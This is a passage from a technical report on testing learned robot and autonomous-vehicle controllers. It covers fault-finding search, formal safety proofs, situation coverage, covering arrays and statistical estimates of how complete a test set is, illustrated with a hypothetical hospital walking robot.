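A second form, Novelty Search, ignores reward and looks only for new behaviour. For the walker, it found 90 percent more faults than random testing with one choice of axes and about 20 percent fewer with another. MAP-Elites found more faults than random testing did for each of the four choices of axes.

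Varied failures may be the most useful for repair. Kang and colleagues retrained the walking controller on the crashes from each method, then searched it again with all six methods. SeqDivFuzz had supplied by far the fewest crashes, but its set was the only one that led every method to find fewer after retraining. Retraining on QDFuzz's crashes meant that QDFuzz itself found 41.5 percent fewer afterwards. On 1,000 random starts, however, this retrained controller failed 19 times, compared with 16 before retraining. The difference is too small to show that the controller had become worse, but it gives no sign of improvement. Finding fewer crashes after a repair therefore does not establish that the robot will fall less often in ordinary use.

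Testers can also spread out the starting conditions, which they control directly, without measuring the states that follow. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, do this and try the hardest conditions first. One reason is that reward is a poor guide once a controller is well trained. In a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, every successful run earns the same reward, so testers can't use reward to distinguish runs that nearly failed from easy successes.

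The method places each new test in the largest gap left by the earlier ones. Suppose that four tests have used slopes of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from level to the steepest permitted ramp. The next test uses 1, which is 0.3 from its nearest neighbour, and the one after that uses 0.5. When there are several conditions, such as slope, friction and load, the method chooses a value in the largest gap for one condition, then considers only the earlier tests close to that value when it repeats this for the next condition. A further adjustment shifts the early tests towards conditions the tester expects to be difficult.

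On four standard tasks, the method reduced testing effort by more than half compared with random testing. Lin and colleagues found that some failures filled a connected block of starting conditions, which testers tend to hit when they try the hardest cases first. Other failures were isolated points, for which spreading tests evenly was the best remaining strategy. Isolated failures count against the uniformity hypothesis, because testers can't detect one from a passed test right beside it.

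### Proving states safe without testing them

None of these methods gives any assurance about a state that no run has visited. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, show how to obtain one if the tester has a model of the environment. The model must contain:

- a finite list of states
- a finite list of actions
- the probability of each next state, for every state and action
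- the probability of starting in each state.

The tester must also write the safety rule in formal logic and set the lowest acceptable probability that the controller will follow it. The controller must always choose the same action in the same state.

In this simplified example with invented numbers, the hospital requires a probability of at least 0.99 that the robot stays upright over the next step. On a dry, level floor, every possible action keeps the robot upright with a probability of 0.999 or more. The tester can mark this state as safe without checking what the controller does, because even the worst action meets the requirement. On a damp ramp, a short step keeps the robot upright with a probability of 0.999, but a long step does so with a probability of only 0.90. The tester therefore has to check which step the controller takes, and can mark this state as safe too if it takes the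 short one.

The full method applies the same reasoning over many steps. For each state, it computes a pessimistic estimate, which assumes the most dangerous action in every state not yet checked, and an optimistic one, which assumes the safest. The method proves a state safe once its pessimistic estimate reaches the required probability, and unsafe once its optimistic estimate falls below that probability. It then checks the controller in the states where the choice of action matters most and recalculates both estimates.

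Pranger and colleagues needed 33 checks to classify all 196 states in a small grid with slippery tiles around a pool of lava, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe. When they checked states in random order, they had to check almost all of them. They also examined drone controllers designed to be safe, in a model with 25,517 states. In the two strongest wind settings, they found 15 and 775 states where the controller behaved unsafely even though a safe choice existed.

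For larger problems, the method groups similar states and tests only some of them. In a skiing game with about 2.2 million states, Pranger and colleagues tested a fifth of the states in each group. They marked the whole group as unsafe if any tested state failed, and as safe otherwise. This reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five, but it loses the guarantee that the pessimistic estimate provides. Marking untested states as safe relies on the uniformity hypothesis, and Pranger and colleagues acknowledge that this can miss unsafe behaviour.

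Even without grouping, the guarantee holds only for the model. If the real damp ramp is more slippery than the model assumes, the proof does not apply to it. Nobody could list 10³⁶ states for the hospital robot and the probabilities of moving between them. A coarser model could have 200 corridor positions, 3 floor types, 4 speeds and 5 distances to the nearest person, or 12,000 states in total, fewer than the drone's. This might be enough to check software that decides when to slow down, but not the walking controller, which responds to joint angles and body tilt. Each of the 12,000 states would include many different postures, and the controller might step safely from one and fall from another.

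## How can the situations a robot may meet be divided and counted?

Testers can also list conditions and events in the robot's surroundings, such as a damp floor, a ramp, a bed in a doorway or a patient on crutches, and count how many the trials have included. Alexander and colleagues call this situation coverage. It doesn't depend on how the controller works internally, so it suits a trained network as well as hand-written code.

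### What requirements and scripted tests leave out

In one of Alexander and colleagues' examples, a courier robot drives along a cold city road and watches for ice. Two cars crash ahead. The robot steers around them across snow-covered grass, but its wheels don't grip and it slides towards a group of children. Tests that cover all the code and requirements won't reveal the problem if both leave out snow, and scripted scenarios may miss it too. A tester could well have scripted such a crash and checked that the robot steers onto the grass, but with dry grass. Testers usually write few scenarios and vary each one little, while much of the trouble starts after the robot departs from the scripted events.

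A list of situations helps only if it includes the ones the robot may meet, such as snow. Alexander and colleagues think testers are more likely to include them if they list the elements of the outside world, such as terrain, weather and other road users, than if they work from the requirements. People who write tests from the requirements may repeat the programmers' wrong assumptions.

Testers can measure situation coverage on a large or a small scale. On the large scale, they record what a trial's set-up includes, such as a ramp on the route or a bed in the corridor. On the small scale, they record what the robot does during the run, such as following a moving bed or passing one in a doorway. Large-scale coverage is easy to plan but can mislead, because the robot may never go near the bed. Small-scale coverage is more convincing but harder to achieve, because testers have to predict from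 the starting conditions how a run will unfold.

They must also decide how to combine the items. Alexander and colleagues give the example of a simulated car that can meet 15 shapes of junction and four kinds of road user. There are 19 cases to cover if each item has to occur once, and 60 if the car has to meet every kind of road user at every shape of junction. Testing all 60 could reveal that the controller wrongly predicts bicycles will clear a junction as fast as cars do, but only if the bicycle also comes from the right direction at the right moment. The researchers therefore suggest covering each case in about ten different runs.

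### From a domain to a single test

The hospital robot's operational design domain requires only that it cope with beds, ramps and two kinds of floor. Testers need several steps to turn this into trials. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) describes three levels of detail that are now standard in car testing. The values for the robot are invented.

| Level | What it contains | Hospital robot |
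|---|---|---|
| Functional | a description in words | a bed comes out of a doorway ahead of the robot |
| Logical | parameters with ranges | bed speed 0.3 to 1.5 m/s, distance 1 to 5 m, floor friction 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Concrete | one value for each parameter | 0.9 m/s, 2.4 m, 0.5 |

The ranges of a logical scenario contain infinitely many concrete ones. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, make them countable by treating the scenario as a space with a volume. Each test also gets a small volume of its own, which extends a chosen tolerance to either side of the tested value:

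scenario volume = (lengths of all ranges, multiplied) × (combinations of the either-or conditions)

volume of one test = (2 × tolerance, multiplied over all ranges)

tests needed = scenario volume / volume of one test

Suppose the tolerances for the bed scenario are 0.1 m/s, 0.25 m and 0.05, and that it can take place on vinyl or carpet, by day or by night, which makes four combinations. The scenario volume is 1.2 × 4 × 0.5 × 4 = 9.6, and one test has a volume of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the testers need 960 tests. The coverage ratio is the share of these tests that the robot passes, so a robot that passes 900 has a ratio of 94 percent. Failed tests don't count towards this ratio, whereas a neuron or a state counts as covered whether the robot passes or fails.

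The result depends heavily on the tolerances, since halving all three raises the number of tests from 960 to 7,680. Each tolerance puts a number on the uniformity hypothesis, and Zhao and colleagues simply assume that engineers will one day agree on how much of the space a single test can represent. The ratio also gives every part of the space the same weight, but 94 percent is a poor result if the 60 failed tests all involve a slippery floor outside the busiest ward.

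Some tests may be impossible to pass. A bed that shoots out one metre ahead of the robot may leave no controller enough time to stop. Zhao and colleagues require extra evidence that such a test is impossible before testers set it aside. Kang and colleagues' rule, which counted a crash only if a second controller had completed the same test, is one practical way to sort such cases.

### Combining factors without testing everything

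The bed scenario has five parameters. A fuller description of the hospital robot's surroundings might have eight factors with four values each:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Floor | vinyl, carpet, tile, rubber mat |
| Wetness | dry, damp, wet, soapy |
| Slope | level, gentle ramp up, steep ramp up, steep ramp down |
| Light | day, evening, night, flickering |
| Load | none, light, heavy, heavy on one side |
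| Nearest person | none, walking, on crutches, in a wheelchair |
| Nearest object | none, bed, cleaning cart, open door |
| Movement | starting, slow, normal speed, turning |

Eight factors with four values each give 4⁸, or 65,536, combinations. At four minutes per trial, a single robot would need 182 days without a break to try each of them once. There are only 448 pairs of values, because the eight factors form 28 pairs, each with 16 combinations of values. Similarly, there are 56 groups of three factors with 64 combinations each, which makes 3,584 triples.

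One trial covers many of these at once, because it has a value for every factor and so includes 28 pairs and 56 triples. A covering array is a set of tests that exploits this. For pairs, it guarantees that every value of each factor occurs at least once together with every value of every other factor. A smaller example with three factors shows how it works:

| Trial | Floor | Light | Person nearby |
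|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dry | day | no |
| 2 | dry | night | yes |
| 3 | damp | day | yes |
| 4 | damp | night | no |

Four trials cover all twelve pairs, while trying every combination would take eight. The hospital robot's eight factors need at least 16 trials, because any two factors have 16 pairs of values and a trial can include only one of them. Sixteen trials are in fact too few for eight factors, but 28 are enough and would take less than two hours. Covering all the triples takes at least 64 trials.

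Pairwise testing saves trials by assuming that one value, or two values together, are enough to cause a failure, whatever the other factors are. The four trials above would miss a failure that occurs only when the robot meets a person on a damp floor at night. The assumption is often reasonable for written code, because a faulty line may depend on only one or two conditions. But a network uses all of its inputs for every command, so its failures may well depend on three or more factors. For any three factors, the 28 trials can include at most 28 of the 64 combinations, so they miss more than half.

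Pairwise testing also assumes that the failure occurs every time the two values occur together. If the robot falls on one damp ramp in ten, a single trial on a damp ramp has a 90 percent chance of missing the failure. In a set of 28 trials, each pair occurs less than twice on average. A covering array is therefore a good way to arrange the first trials of a learned controller, but it can't show how often the controller fails.

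Random trials come close to matching a covering array. If testers drew every value at random with equal probability, 28 trials would cover about 84 percent of the 448 pairs on average, and 100 trials would cover all but about one. An array is most useful when trials are expensive, as on a real robot. In a simulator that can run thousands of trials overnight, testers gain little from planning to cover every pair, though they may still gain from planning to cover larger groups of values.

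### Sorting runs that have already taken place

Robots and cars also produce recordings of ordinary work, and testers can check which situations those recordings contain. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, propose four measures for this. The first asks whether the recorded scenarios cover the operational design domain. It needs a list of scenario categories, such as "a bed crosses the robot's path", and a list of tags for relevant conditions, such as "damp floor". Each tag in each category forms a box, and the testers decide that they want at least n recordings in every box:

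tag coverage = (recordings in each box, counting at most n, added up) / (n × number of boxes)

Suppose the hospital wants ten recordings per box and has the following (invented) numbers:

| Category | Damp floor | Night |
|---|---|---|
| A bed crosses the path | 4 | 12 |
| A person walks ahead | 10 | 30 |

The sum is 4 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 34 out of 40, so coverage is 85 percent. The extra recordings of people at night can't make up for the shortage of recordings of beds on damp floors. A plain total of 56 recordings would not have shown that shortage.

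The other three measures show how fully the categories account for what is in the recordings. Time coverage is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario. Actor coverage is the share of relevant road users that play a main part in at least one scenario. The last measure combines the two by taking the share of each road user's time near the car that was part of a scenario, then averaging over all road users.

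De Gelder and colleagues tried these measures on drone footage of more than 100,000 vehicles on German motorways, using ten scenario categories and 18 tags. Tag coverage was 100 percent with ten recordings per box, although the rarest category, merging into an occupied lane, occurred only 819 times. Time coverage was about 75 percent. In the remaining quarter, no other vehicle did anything that matched the ten categories. Actor coverage reached 100 percent only for vehicles directly ahead in the same lane and at most 10 metres away.

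Testers can raise time coverage to 100 percent without learning anything. In the motorway data, they would only need to add one category, "no vehicle ahead". De Gelder and colleagues warn that a category as broad as "driving on a motorway" has the same effect, and that software which wrongly detects scenarios also raises the figure. A low figure is more informative, because testers can look at the moments or road users that no category describes. For the hospital robot, these might be the moments when a child runs alongside it.

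Schallau and colleagues sort recordings of a car with a tree of features. The tree first divides them into "junction", "single lane" and "several lanes", and then by the features that are possible there. This excludes impossible combinations, such as changing lanes on a road with only one. A logical formula determines whether a recording has a given feature. For example, a car counts as driving through a junction if it was in one for at least 80 percent of the recording. Each combination of features that the tree allows is one class, and coverage is the share of classes that appear in the recordings.

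The recordings came from 100 simulated runs of five minutes with up to 200 cars each. By treating each car in turn as the one under test, the researchers obtained 1,104 hours of driving, which they cut into 113,767 pieces. Coverage fell steeply as they combined more kinds of feature:

| Features in the tree | Classes covered |
|---|---|
| Roads and traffic signs | 100% |
| Weather, time of day and amount of traffic | 97% |
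| Other road users | 72% |
| Roads, signs and other road users | 48% |
| All features | 26% |

More driving of the same kind would have helped only slowly, because most of it would have repeated common classes. In the fourth of these trees, 15 classes accounted for three quarters of all the pieces, and the rest were spread over the other 160 classes that occurred. The hospital should expect the same pattern in its own recordings, since most of them will show a dry corridor with nobody in the way.

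With all features, 3,702 classes were missing, too many to read through. Schallau and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of features that never occurred together and found only five, including a yield sign in heavy traffic and overtaking at a red light. The yield sign never occurred in heavy traffic because the three simulated towns had only one, on a small side road. Testers can address a gap like that by adding a busier junction to the map.

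### Does situation coverage find more faults?

To compare ways of choosing tests, researchers plant faults in a system and count how many each method finds. Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, did this with a simple car that has to find a target on a road network without hitting anything or leaving its lane. They described each map by three distances: from the car's start to the target, from the target to the nearest obstacle, and from the target to the junction before it. They divided each distance into six levels, which gave 216 boxes.

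The coverage-guided method drew 20,000 random maps and ran only those that fell into an empty box. It filled about 170 boxes. With the same computing time, plain random testing ran 218 maps and filled about 78 boxes. If each map had been equally likely to fall into any box, 218 maps would have filled about 137, so the random generator must have produced some kinds of map more often than others. Both methods found all seven planted faults. A map from the guided method revealed 5.05 faults on average, compared with 4.50 for a random map, but random testing ran more maps. Multiplying each average by the number of maps run gives roughly 860 detections for the guided method and 980 for random testing.

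Higher coverage was also a poor predictor of whether testing would reveal faults. When Hawkins and Alexander varied the testing effort so that coverage ranged from 38 to 68 percent, differences in coverage explained only about 17 percent of the variation in how often runs revealed a fault. They had expected a stronger relationship and give several reasons for the result. The car was so immature that about a third of its runs ended in an accident even without planted faults. These accidents hid the subtler faults, so Hawkins and Alexander used only seven of the 20 faults they had prepared, and those seven were all easy to trigger. They predict that coverage will be more useful for mature systems and for faults that need several conditions at once.

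The three distances may also have been the wrong ones. Hawkins and Alexander chose them mainly because they were easy to implement, and very different maps can share the same three values. The guided method's advantage was clearest for two faults that appear only during overtaking. Its maps had longer routes, on which the car had to overtake more often, so route length may explain this advantage better than the variety of situations.

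*Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Tahir and Alexander, 2021) used a more realistic simulator and a car that recognises other vehicles with a trained network. At a T-junction, the car meets one other vehicle in one of 12 ways. Eight conditions, including fog, rain and road friction, have six levels each. The method counts how often it has used each value and favours the least used. It triggered about as many planted faults as random testing, but the researchers value it for revealing more about where the car is weak.

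This method may have had little chance of outperforming random testing. It balances only the 60 single values (12 encounters and 48 levels), and a hundred evenly drawn random tests would almost certainly include all of those anyway. The values form about 20 million combinations, and chance largely decides which of them either method tries.

Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, repeated the experiment with subtler faults to see whether the earlier ones had been too easy to detect. For example, the normal car registers another vehicle when its network is at least 70 percent confident. The earlier fault raised this threshold to 95 percent, and the new one raised it to 80. The researchers expected situation coverage to do better with the subtler faults, but random testing again produced more failures. Under situation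 coverage, the car had fewer failures with one of the new faults than with no planted fault. The researchers suspect that the car's simple software and single camera are responsible. Chance is another likely cause, because braking later should not make a car safer.

Proma and Alexander compared total numbers of failures, so ten collisions of the same kind counted as ten. Situation coverage aims for variety, so a count of distinct faults would be a fairer test. Hawkins and Alexander did count distinct faults, but situation coverage and random testing both found all seven, so the count didn't show which method was better. The cars in all three experiments relied mainly on hand-written control, with at most one trained network for vision. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about a learned walking controller, but they don't suggest that situation coverage finds more faults than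 random testing.

Work on other robots suggests the same. In *SASSI*, Lesage and Alexander (2021) applied situation coverage to robot arms that share a workspace with people, using virtual workers so that nobody could get hurt. Testing guided by their measures did no better than random testing, but the measures helped to narrow down the configurations and find gaps in safety. Proma and Alexander object that this study searched for safety problems rather than uncovered situations. Such a search may find many problems, but it can't be used in a safety case to show how thorough the testing was.

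*Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) found that producing close encounters can conflict with covering many situations. In its tests, simulated pedestrians tried to step in front of a car while it could still avoid them. When there were few pedestrians, the more capable ones produced more of these encounters but lower situation coverage. Each test stopped as soon as an encounter occurred, which left less time for other situations.

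Coverage can also serve as a record of what random tests have included. Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025), in *SCALOFT*, used it this way for a drone that surveys a simulated mine. Their description of the mine included airflow, dust, methane, machinery, wall materials and much else, and allowed thousands of combinations. They reduced it to five questions with two answers each:

- Does the mission require turning a corner?
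- Is there an obstacle on the path?
- Is any waypoint near a wall?
- Is the mine lit or completely dark?
- Is a person present?

This makes 32 situations. The method draws one at random, marks it as covered, flies the mission and checks that the drone doesn't collide with anything and slows down near people. In complete darkness, the drone turned a corner and then hit a bar. The researchers also planted three faults: a three-second delay in noticing a person, a false collision warning every 20 seconds, and too large a tolerance for reaching a waypoint. Each fault led to a violation that the checks detected. This shows that the checks work, but the researchers didn't compare the method with another one, and the 32 situations leave out almost everything in the original description.

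Alexander and colleagues suggested in 2015 that situation coverage might be most valuable for checking tests from other sources, and experiments since then support them. The hospital could draw its trials at random according to the operational profile, then look for situations that no trial has covered. If no trial has combined a steep ramp with an uneven load, the testers can add some that do. An untested situation leaves a gap in the argument for safety, so these trials are worth adding even if they find no more faults than further random trials would.

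### Robots that take instructions

The walking controller has one task. General-purpose robots take spoken or written instructions, so the list of situations has to include what people ask for as well as what surrounds the robot. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, divide this larger space by starting from a base task and changing one thing at a time. A change is visual if it alters what the cameras see at the start, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioural if an expert would have to move differently. These three labels can combine in seven ways. Suppose a later version of the hospital robot has an arm, and the base task is "Put the red box on the trolley":

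| Kind of change | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Visual | someone dims the lights |
| Semantic | "Place the red box on the trolley" |
| Behavioural | the box is heavier than it looks |
| Visual and behavioural | the box stands in a different place |
| Semantic and behavioural | "Put the red box on the trolley slowly" |
| Visual and semantic | the box is blue, and the instruction says "blue box" |
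| All three | "Put the bottle on the trolley", with a bottle instead of the box |

Within these seven categories, Gao and colleagues distinguish 22 axes, such as camera position, reworded instructions, hidden properties of an object, and references to several objects at once. They tested 14 of the axes on real robot arms in more than 1,600 trials. That is roughly 115 trials per axis, split among several controllers and tasks. Openly available models often had trouble with semantic changes, even though their developers had first trained them on huge amounts of internet text. A tester who varied only the lighting and object positions would have missed this weakness.

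The taxonomy covers single changes, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly. If each axis has only two values, changed and unchanged, the 22 axes give about 4.2 million combinations for one task, including 231 in which exactly two things change. In practice an axis has many more values. Lighting, for example, can vary in colour, brightness and direction. A robot with 100 tasks would need 2,200 trials just to try one change on each axis once per task.

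People can phrase a request in endlessly many ways, so testers can report which kinds of rewording they have tried, but not what percentage of all instructions they have covered. The hospital could avoid this problem by accepting only twenty fixed commands. The command would then be a factor with twenty values, which testers could include in a covering array along with the floor and the light.

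## How would testers know which situations are missing from their list?

Situation coverage is the share of the testers' own list that they have tested, so it doesn't measure the list's completeness, which is the share of real-world situations the list includes. If the hospital lists 32 situations and tests them all, its coverage is 100 percent, even if nobody thought of a burst water pipe or a child on a scooter.

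For recorded driving, de Gelder and colleagues divide completeness into two questions: whether the recordings contain everything relevant about the operational design domain, and whether the scenarios taken from them describe everything relevant in the recordings. Coverage can be high even if the answer to both is no. If the hospital robot's camera never detects people in white coats, they will be missing from its recordings, and their absence will not lower any coverage figure for those recordings. A vehicle must also be safe in the conditions it meets, which may differ from those it was designed for. The hospital robot's domain excludes stairs, but someone may leave the door to a staircase open.

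De Gelder's team leaves measuring completeness to future research. Testers can estimate how often the robot will encounter a situation they have missed, even though they can't name those situations.

### The chance that the next encounter is new

I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed a simple estimate of this chance, which Good published in 1953:

chance that the next encounter is of a new type ≈ (types seen exactly once) / (encounters so far)

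Suppose the hospital robot has logged 1,000 encounters with people, objects and changes of floor, and 12 types of encounter occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that its next encounter will be of a new type is 12/1,000, or 1.2 percent, which is about one in 83.

This works because, for an encounter picked at random from the log, there is a 12 in 1,000 chance that its type doesn't appear among the other 999. The next encounter will be compared with all 1,000 instead of 999, so its chance of being a new type is about the same.

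*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's expected squared error at no more than about 0.62/n for n encounters, in the least favourable case. For 1,000 encounters, that corresponds to a typical error of up to 2.5 percentage points, about twice the hospital's estimate of 1.2 percent. The hospital's error is probably smaller, but it could easily have seen 8 or 16 one-off types by chance instead of 12, which would have made the estimate 0.8 or 1.6 percent.

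The estimate is less reliable when the sample is small. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answers one question 15 times. Three of the answers occur only once, so the estimate is 20 percent, close to the 21 percent built into the example. If one of the repeated answers had been another one-off, the estimate would have been 27 percent. The paper proposes a correction that moves the estimate towards 50 percent when the estimate depends heavily on one-off observations. On artificial data the correction did about as well as the original formula, so it can't replace a longer log.

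New types of encounter aren't necessarily dangerous, but they can account for much of the risk even when they are rare. If the robot falls in 1 of every 1,000 familiar encounters and 1 of every 10 new ones (these figures are also invented), more than half of its falls happen in the 1.2 percent of encounters that are new.

### What the estimate assumes

The encounters have to be a random sample of real use. Trials from a covering array don't qualify, because the testers chose how often each condition occurs.

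The encounters should also be independent. If a pipe bursts, the robot may cross the flooded corridor 20 times in one morning. If the log counts each crossing as an encounter, flooding is no longer a type seen once, and the estimate comes out too low. Testers can reduce the problem by counting the morning's crossings as one encounter. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) warns that software updates and changing environments can break the assumptions of independence and constant rates in models of vehicle failures. The same can happen here, because an updated controller may take the robot into different situations.

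Finally, testers need to set a rule in advance for when two encounters count as the same type, such as having the same floor, slope and nearest object. The rule can cover types that nobody has seen, because a new encounter can combine these features in a way that nobody has listed. Without a rule, testers could file every odd event under "other" and get an estimate near zero.

### Software testing as species discovery

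Ecologists use the same estimate to judge how many species a survey has missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies it to fuzzing, with test inputs in place of animals. In the main example, a fuzzer called AFL tested libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads image files. Each species was a combination of the path an input took through the program and whether the input crashed it.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
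|---|---|---|
| Inputs tested | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of all paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

The last row uses a second formula, the Chao1 estimate:

total types ≈ types seen + (types seen once)² / (2 × types seen twice)

After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, 70 of them exactly twice, which gives an estimated total of about 6,370. After a week and 973 million inputs, it had found 5,392, and the estimated total had dropped to 5,408. If the later estimate is right, the early one was about 18 percent too high.

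The fuzzer found no crash in that week. A crashing path counts as its own species, so the first crash would be a new species, and the chance of a crash is at most the chance of a new species. The hospital can do the same by counting "damp ramp, fell" and "damp ramp, stayed upright" as different types. Otherwise the chance of a new type doesn't limit the chance of a fall, because the robot can fall in a situation it has met many times. Even with separate types, the limit is loose, and a confidence bound based on the number of trials without a fall would usually be tighter.

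Böhme tested the estimates in 8.2 months of fuzzing across six programs and found them reasonably accurate. However, AFL doesn't sample at random, and neither do other fuzzers that build on promising inputs. The non-random sampling caused one large error in the libjpeg-turbo example. Ten minutes into the run, the forecast was that 71.7 percent of statements would be covered at 15 minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3 percent.

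The results hold only for inputs that AFL can generate, just as simulated driving can reveal only what the simulator contains. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) proposes tests in simulated natural traffic, partly to find kinds of failure that predefined scenarios miss.

### Have all the scenario types turned up?

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, start from the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets of football stickers a collector has to buy to get every player. Their method has four steps:

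1. Sort recorded driving into types, such as lane changes and emergency braking, and calculate how often each occurs.
2. Add an imaginary type that the recordings don't contain, with a chosen frequency such as 1 in 10,000.
3. Draw types at random until every type has come up, including the imaginary one. Repeat this many times in simulation.
4. Find the number of draws that was enough in 95 or 99 percent of the repetitions. If the real collection is larger and has no new type in it, stop collecting.

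In the paper's highway example, the collection has 50,000 samples covering 45 types of situation. For a hypothetical type with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, reaching the 99 percent level takes 46,561 samples, so the collection is large enough. For a frequency of 1 in 100,000, it takes 512,982, so more samples are needed. These frequencies are invented, as are those in two of the other three examples. The fourth uses published US driving data but has only six types. The results therefore illustrate the method and don't show that any real list is complete.

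When the imaginary type is much rarer than all the others, a short formula gives almost the same answer. The probability of not seeing a type with frequency p in n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. It falls to 5 percent at about n = 3/p and to 1 percent at about n = 4.6/p.

The calculation in the worked case shows that if one type with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 or more existed, the collection would very probably include it. Hauer and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion than this supports, that with a probability of 99 percent no unseen type that frequent exists. If there were 100 such types, the chance of missing at least one would be about 49 percent. The method also sets no limit on the number of rarer types or on their total frequency, which the Good-Turing estimate measures.

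Hauer's team also warns that collecting more data in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal scenarios typical of the mountains. Similarly, the hospital could log another 50,000 encounters on its wards without learning anything about the loading dock.

### Why finer categories make the list look less complete

Splitting types into finer ones can raise the Good-Turing estimate but never lower it. An encounter that was the only one of its type remains so, while a type seen twice may become two types seen once each. The estimate is zero if the hospital puts all 1,000 encounters into a single type, "the robot walks", and 100 percent if it records every distance to the millimetre, which makes every encounter unique.

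The coupon-collector method is also sensitive to this choice. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025), Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues applied the method to drone footage of German motorways. They trained a network to sort three-second recordings into 64, 128 or 253 categories. The table shows how many samples each list needs at the 95 percent level.

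| Source | Types | Imaginary type: 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hauer and colleagues | 15 | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| Hauer and colleagues | 45 | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| Hauer and colleagues | 30, some very rare | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |
| Roßberg and colleagues | 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| Roßberg and colleagues | 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
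| Roßberg and colleagues | 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

The 9,841 recordings used for training would be enough for 64 categories in the first column, but not for 128. Roßberg's team thinks this contradicts the 2019 finding that the number of types doesn't matter. The third row largely resolves the contradiction, because the number of recordings needed depends mainly on how rare the rarest type is, and finer sorting creates rarer types. In the last column, where the imaginary type is rarer than the rest, the number of categories makes almost no difference.

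These figures are approximate because the researchers ran 100,000 simulations, and the full calculation would have taken trillions. The frequencies also differ from those of real traffic, because the researchers had balanced the recordings to make staying in lane about as common as changing lanes to the left or right.

They found no reliable way to choose the number of categories. Recordings in finer categories were more alike, but using finer categories didn't help the network predict whether a car would change lanes. In principle, under the uniformity hypothesis, a type is fine enough if the robot behaves the same way throughout it. Testers can check this only in part, so the hospital should report the estimate for several levels of detail, along with the rule that defines each level.

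In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extend the idea to types that have occurred too rarely, for example fewer than five times. They divided 14 activities recorded by wearable sensors into 44 and then 78 states by adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, and the share of states with too few examples rose. With a still finer division, about 95 percent of use fell into states with fewer than five examples. They got the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code.

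Both results depend as much on how the cases were sorted as on the data, since 275 admissions spread over many codes will leave most codes with few cases. The published figures also treat each state's share of the sample as its probability, so states that never occurred in the sample add nothing to them.

Neither of these recent studies uses records from a working fleet of robots or cars. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) proposes, as future work, labelling the logs of driverless cars with 21 kinds of behaviour and calculating how well the logs cover them. That calculation would not measure whether the list of behaviours is complete.

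### A long tail of rare events

Finding a missing situation helps most when few are missing. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary worlds in which a self-driving car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles. The last two rows of this table show the expected Good-Turing estimate, counting only the surprises, and are this report's own calculations from Koopman's numbers.

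| | 100 types of surprise | 100,000 types of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Each type occurs once per | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Seen in a billion miles of testing | all, about ten times each | about 1% of types |
| Effect of fixing every type seen | with luck, all are fixed | one surprise per 1.01 million miles |
| Next surprise is new, after 100 million miles | 37% | 99.9% |
| Next surprise is new, after a billion miles | almost 0% | 99% |

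In the second world, a billion miles of testing and a thousand repairs make the car only 1 percent safer. Testers can use the Good-Turing estimate to tell the two worlds apart after 100 million miles, when the car has had about 100 surprises. They can't after ten surprises, because in both worlds nearly all of them would be of types seen only once. By the coupon-collector calculation, testers would need to drive about 760 million miles in the first world and 1.4 trillion in the second to have a 95 percent chance of seeing every type.

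The hospital can run the same check on a log of stumbles. If 90 of the first 100 stumbles are of a kind that occurred only once, repairing them one at a time will achieve little. The fuzzing example looked more like the first world, because the number of paths seen once fell from 447 to 95 as the number of inputs doubled. With a very long tail, that number would have roughly doubled. But a single program is a much more closed environment than a road, and a hospital corridor is probably somewhere in between.

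*What's Hard About Long Tails?* argues that rare problems are numerous because the world has so many dimensions that can combine, and that patching one problem won't fix the others. The second claim is less certain for a learned controller, because training the robot on one kind of slip may also help it with others. But the training may not correct even the first kind. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman cites a March 2026 report on a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's driverless taxis to stop for school buses.

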